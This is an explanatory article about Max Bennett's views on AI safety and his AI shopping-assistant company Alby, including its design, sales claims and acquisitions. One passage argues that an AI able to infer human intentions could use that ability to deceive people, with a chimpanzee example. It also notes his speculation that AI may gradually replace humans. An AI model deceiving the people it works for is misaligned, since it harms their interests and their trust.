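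Bennett's main argument about AI safety starts from a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which someone asks a very capable AI to maximize a factory's paperclip output and it turns the whole Earth into paperclips. On Brain Inspired, Bennett said that a human manager would never make this mistake, because the manager would imagine what the boss actually wanted. He therefore considers this ability, called mentalizing, a very important part of making AI safe.

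He connects it with a technique called inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Pieter Abbeel helped develop. If a self-driving car merely copies a human driver, it also copies the driver's constant small corrections and makes them at the wrong moments. With inverse reinforcement learning, the system first infers the driver's goal, such as staying in the lane, and then trains itself to achieve it. Chimpanzees seem to do something similar. After they watch a person open a puzzle box, they copy the useful steps and skip the obviously irrelevant ones.

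Bennett also described a difficulty with his proposal. People understand one another partly by imagining themselves in the other person's place, which works because their brains and preferences are alike. An AI without human preferences could not rely on this, but one with them might also acquire the human desire for status and dominance, which he hoped nobody would build in. He called this a hard problem and did not offer a solution.

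Bennett was bolder in his written summary. He gave the argument a heading that placed the secret of AI safety in monkey brains, and wrote that the newer areas of the primate brain contain an "algorithmic blueprint" for machines that can mentalize. On the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, however, he said his account was definitely not detailed enough to supply that blueprint.

The larger weakness is that an AI can understand what people want and still pursue different goals. One of Bennett's own examples shows this. The researcher Emil Menzel showed a chimpanzee named Belle where he had hidden food, and another chimpanzee, Rock, kept taking it from her. Belle began to wait until Rock looked away. Rock then pretended to look away, and Belle started leading him in the wrong direction before running back to the food. Each worked out what the other intended and used that understanding to deceive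 the other. Mentalizing could prevent the misunderstanding in the paperclip story, but an AI with different goals could also use it to deceive people.

Bennett also sees risks beyond misunderstanding. He told Hiott that people can use AI, like nuclear energy, in dangerous or beneficial ways. His hopes for AI included a patient personal tutor for every student and good medical advice for people who live far from a leading hospital.

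In December 2023 Bennett described three possible long-term outcomes. People might hold AI back, through regulation or other means, so that it remains a tool, they might merge with it, or it might replace them. He thought replacement more likely than a merger and imagined it as gradual and voluntary, with people coming to prefer AI "children" who never die or get sick. He found a merger appealing but unlikely, because fully recording someone's thoughts would require measuring every neuron in the brain. He gave no probabilities, and his forecast assumes that people remain free to make this choice.

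He has also asked what people might owe to AI. In 2024 he speculated that the capacity to suffer arose with the neocortex, which would give a rat moral weight similar to a human's. He had no good way to tell whether an AI deserved moral weight too, because people assume that others are conscious based on the similarity of their brains, and that reasoning does not carry over to a machine.

### Reception

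The publisher's endorsements came from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, Friston, LeDoux, Redish, and Dileep George, an AI researcher who co-founded Numenta with Jeff Hawkins. On The Cognitive Revolution, Bennett named everyone except Kahneman as a mentor. Friston had also reviewed his first paper, and Redish's experiments supply some of the main evidence for the third breakthrough. The mentors' praise shows that specialists who knew Bennett's work respected it, but it is not an independent assessment.

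Interviewers who had read the book closely gave more useful responses. Paul Middlebrooks, the neuroscientist who hosts Brain Inspired, called it patient, careful and well written, but wondered why the breakthroughs formed such a neat list of five. He also said that the more he learned, the less willing he was to say that a given brain area performs a given function. Bennett agreed that the wish for clean functions is almost certainly a mistake, and said he had taken an evolutionary approach partly to avoid it. But the mistake is hard to avoid in a scheme that matches new brain structures to new abilities at every stage.

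Labenz bought the book as soon as he saw the title and had come to use its five breakthroughs to think about new AI systems. He also asked how clearly the breakthroughs were separated, since the ability to map three-dimensional space could count as a separate one. Bennett accepted that someone else might reasonably divide the same history into three steps or seven. He had looked for studies of whether lampreys, which belong to one of the oldest vertebrate lineages, navigate with a mental map, but had found none. If they don't, he said, there would be a case for adding a step between the first vertebrates and the first with jaws.

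The New Statesman also ran a personality interview, *Max Bennett’s Q&A* (1 October 2023), which covered his heroes and his dislike of self-congratulatory LinkedIn posts.

Bennett told Lux Capital in 2024 that academics had responded especially well to the book and had invited him to several of their conferences. He thought some found it refreshing that an outsider had attempted a synthesis that would not have helped them get tenure. He said he would make the book less technical if he could write it again, because insecurity had led him to include too much detail to prove he had done the research.

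## What did Alby do, and what became of it?

Alby made an AI shopping assistant for retailers' sites that answers shoppers' questions about products and often anticipates them. It relied on a large language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Bennett was chief executive, and his co-founder, Kenny Teng, was chief technology officer. Teng had earlier founded Planoly, a tool for planning social media posts. Like Bennett, he had worked at Goldman Sachs, according to Bluecore.

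Bennett's biography for eTail Palm Springs dates Alby's founding to 2023. When Bluecore announced in November 2024 that it had bought the company, he said the team had spent "the last two years" studying what retailers and shoppers needed from AI. That would put the start of the work in late 2022, about when OpenAI released ChatGPT, so he may have begun before he set up the company. The Web Radar's company database entry, *Alby*, gives 2020 instead, which is hard to reconcile with either statement. That entry is also the only source for Alby's funding, which it lists as $7.6 million without naming investors. The doubtful founding date is a reason to treat that amount with caution too.

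### From a chatbot to questions on the page

Alby's early aim was broader than a single assistant. The Daily Beast described it as helping companies put large language models into their websites. In eTail Palm Springs' *Exclusive Preview*, an interview before a conference speech, Bennett called it a platform for experiments. A retailer could try an AI feature on a small share of its visitors, vary the model's instructions or training, and see what people responded to. He had run such tests with several very large brands for over a year, and said nobody really knew yet what the right design was.

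*What Is Conversational Commerce?*, an article by O'Brien for Bluecore's website, reports Bennett's account of the first test, which failed. The team connected a model like ChatGPT to a retailer's catalogue and documents, and put it on the shop's site as a chatbot. Only 0.3 percent of visitors clicked on it. Most of them asked about returns or other support matters, and revenue did not rise. Bennett concluded that people associate chatbots with questions like "Where is my order?", so an assistant meant to sell products had to look like something else. The team moved it onto the product page and had it suggest questions.

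O'Brien's example is a page on the site of evo, a sports retailer with 942 pairs of skis for sale. A shopper opens the page for one pair because she likes the green. Among the product details are a few ready-made questions, including "How do these skis handle at speed?" If she clicks on that one, the retailer can infer that she is probably an advanced skier, since most beginners don't want to go fast enough to care. The next questions therefore suit an expert, including one about the skis' rocker profile, the way they curve up from the snow. Bennett said that a skier's level dictates almost everything she buys, but that nobody wants to fill out a form about it.

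Alby could write many of these questions in advance. Shopify Spy's *Alby*, a copy of the company's app store listing on the e-commerce platform Shopify, describes software that generates separate questions and answers for each product and picks questions likely to lead to a sale.

To answer a question, the assistant first searches the material the retailer has supplied, such as the catalogue, product documents, customer reviews and answers from other shoppers. A language model then writes the reply. Bluecore's *alby Product-Specific Terms* (2025) show that both steps used other companies' models, and the Shopify listing called the assistant "ChatGPT-powered". Alby's own work was therefore mostly choosing the questions, connecting the model to the retailer's data and giving the retailer control over the result.

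The retailer also controls the assistant's tone, its role and the limits on what it may discuss, and staff can read the conversations and correct the settings, according to alby's *The Customer Experience Agent*. The company also advertised rules that reduce hallucinations, false statements that a model produces as fluently as true ones, but did not explain how the rules work. The e-commerce director at evo, a retailer, says in alby's *Better experience for shoppers. More control for brands* that evo's customer care team asked Alby questions too.

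An assistant built this way is only as accurate as the retailer's information. If the catalogue wrongly lists a pair of jeans as pure cotton, the assistant will probably repeat the mistake. In an earlier version of the terms, from January 2025, Bluecore had retailers acknowledge that the material they supplied mainly determined the assistant's output.

### Did it raise sales?

All the published results come from Alby, Bluecore or customers they chose to quote. Bluecore said at the time of the sale that shoppers who used the assistant were twice as likely to buy as other shoppers. Michael Hughes, chief executive of the mattress retailer PlushBeds, said in RTIH's *Plushbeds, WAYB, DENALI Electronics among early retailers on Shopify* that Alby engaged 15 percent of the site's traffic, answered 6,000 questions a month and achieved a conversion rate (the share of visitors who buy) five times higher.

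Shoppers who were already interested inflate these comparisons, as they did BCBG's figure for its triggered emails. If the assistant had caused the whole difference at PlushBeds, with 15 percent of visitors buying at five times the usual rate, total orders would have risen by about 60 percent. Hughes reported no increase near that size.

O'Brien reports a 2.15 percent rise in revenue per session, which is more useful than the larger figures because it covers all visits, including those in which the shopper did not click on a question. The smaller rise is what one would expect if the larger figures mostly reflect who chooses to click. It would be good evidence if Bluecore had shown the assistant to a random half of visitors and compared them with the rest, but O'Brien does not describe the comparison.

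Bluecore also credited Alby with as much as $40 million a year in extra revenue for one unnamed retailer. For a 2.15 percent rise to produce that much, the retailer would need about $1.9 billion in annual online sales. This is possible, since Alby's customers included one of the world's largest television shopping companies, but few retailers could expect a similar sum. Alby puts the figure for evo at just over $3 million a year. Bennett's conference biography claims more than $200 million across all brands, but doesn't give the period covered or explain how the figure was calculated.

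The same biography says that Alby was answering questions for over 30 million shoppers a month. That is hard to believe, because Alby's assistants had held only 20 million conversations in total by November 2025 (alby, 2025). The larger number probably counts everyone who visited a page where the assistant appeared. The 20 million conversations contained 39 million messages, or fewer than two each, so the typical shopper seems to have asked only a question or two. Shoppers' average satisfaction score was 81 percent.

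The equipment retailer Northern Tool reported benefits that do not depend on the sales figures. It said that Alby answered over 75,000 questions a week, and that the most common ones showed where the retailer's product descriptions needed work.

### Two sales in eighteen months

Bluecore bought Alby on 12 November 2024, according to MergerLinks' *Bluecore completed the acquisition of alby* (2024). It did not disclose the financial terms, so it is unclear how well the founders or their investors did. Axios, which first reported the deal, wrote that retail technology companies had to add generative AI to their products or risk becoming obsolete. Bluecore also knew Alby before the deal, since Bennett had co-founded both companies and two of Alby's large customers were already Bluecore's.

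Bennett rejoined Bluecore to lead the product with Teng. The plan was to combine the assistant with Bluecore's triggered marketing. An email about an abandoned cart could include questions the shopper was likely to have about the product. An unfinished conversation with the assistant could also trigger a message. Bennett also said that by late February 2025 ordinary marketing emails would contain openers such as "Help me pick a summer outfit".

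In May 2025 Bluecore announced that Alby was available to retailers on Shopify, which many small shops use. This was closer to a relaunch than a first release, since Shopify Spy dates the original app to 4 March 2024 and the Shopify App Store's *Alby* listing carried a customer review from that August. Two months after the relaunch, Bluecore added four new tools, which its *alby Transforms AI Shopping From Basic Chatbots to Intelligent Shopping Companions* (2025) presented as a step from answering questions to guiding the whole purchase.

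Small shops do not seem to have adopted Alby widely. In March 2026 the newer listing, Shopify App Store's *alby*, had six reviews. By June the store no longer offered the app, and the three similar apps it suggested each had between 62 and 459 reviews. Reviews are a crude measure of use, though, and Alby's best-known customers, including Wayfair and QVC, were large companies.

Insider One bought Bluecore on 13 May 2026 for cash and equity. Insider One's chief executive, Hande Cilingir, would not give Bloomberg the price but said that Bluecore kept its unicorn status. Outsiders can't easily check this, because part of the payment was in shares of a company that had not yet gone public.

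Alby does not appear to have been the main reason Insider One bought Bluecore. In *Insider One Acquires Bluecore to Strengthen Agentic Customer Engagement Platform*, Chowdhury quotes the chief executives of both companies, and both talked about Bluecore's data on shoppers. By July 2026 Alby had announced the new owner on its website and was still offering a product, a single assistant for sales and support. It could track orders and handle returns, which shoppers had asked the failed chatbot about.

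### Bennett's position since the sale

No dated source establishes what Bennett has done since his name disappeared from Bluecore's list of leaders, some time between June and November 2026. He may have left or taken another post under Insider One.

His biographies are little help. In July 2026 The Lavin Agency still called him Alby's chief executive and said he was "now embarking on a new entrepreneurial venture". This could mean a third company, but it is more likely old text about Alby, since the same passage places the venture after he left Bluecore and published his book. *Meet Max* still described him as Alby's chief executive in December 2025, a year after he had sold the company.

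### His advice to retailers

Bennett's main advice to retailers was to experiment, because what worked for one brand often failed for another. He disagreed with people who expected chatbots to replace websites, and said at eTail Palm Springs that websites would still exist in a hundred years because people are visual and like to browse. He expected each brand to have a single AI that would talk with shoppers on its website and on any other channel they preferred.

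The Lavin Agency advertises a talk in which Bennett warns retailers not to copy large technology companies blindly. Bluecore came close to recommending the opposite in its marketing for Alby. It pointed out that Amazon had put its own assistant, Rufus, all over its product pages, and reasoned that anything Amazon used so widely must be well tested and bringing in revenue. The failed chatbot supports Bennett's more cautious position, since a popular technology did nothing for sales until his team changed how shoppers encountered it.

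In April 2024 Bennett told CosmeticsDesign's *The beauty of AI* that companies adopting language models should concentrate on privacy, accuracy and ease of use. He thought the models would be most useful for fighting misinformation about ingredients. Cosmetics are complicated, so shoppers search online, find contradictory answers and cannot decide what to buy. He said a language model could give them accurate, scientifically supported information, and could also analyze customers' concerns to show a company which false beliefs were spreading.

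But a brand's own assistant is not a neutral source, because it answers mainly from material that the brand supplies, and the brand wants to make a sale. Bennett described the ideal as a good shop assistant who gives "truthful information that drives sales", but he did not say what the software should do when a truthful answer would put the shopper off.

Privacy also became more important as the product developed. The January 2025 terms barred retailers from including personal information in the material they gave Alby. By August the terms allowed the assistant to ask shoppers for their names, order numbers and locations. Alby later told retailers that their most valuable customer data was already in the chat, and offered to use it to build a profile of each shopper.

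Bennett named three developments that retailers should watch: models that handle images as well as text, better reasoning that would reduce errors, and continual learning. Continual learning was also his main technical concern when he discussed brains and AI. Here he said it might one day help retailers keep up with shoppers' changing tastes, but he did not describe it as a feature of Alby.

Bennett does not appear to have said publicly that Alby's design draws on his brain research. When eTail's interviewer asked how his book related to e-commerce, he replied that it examines where AI falls short of human understanding, and that knowing this helps retailers judge what AI can do for shoppers. The closest to such a claim is The Lavin Agency's statement that his new venture uses "next-generation AI thinking and architecture", a phrase that does not mention the brain.
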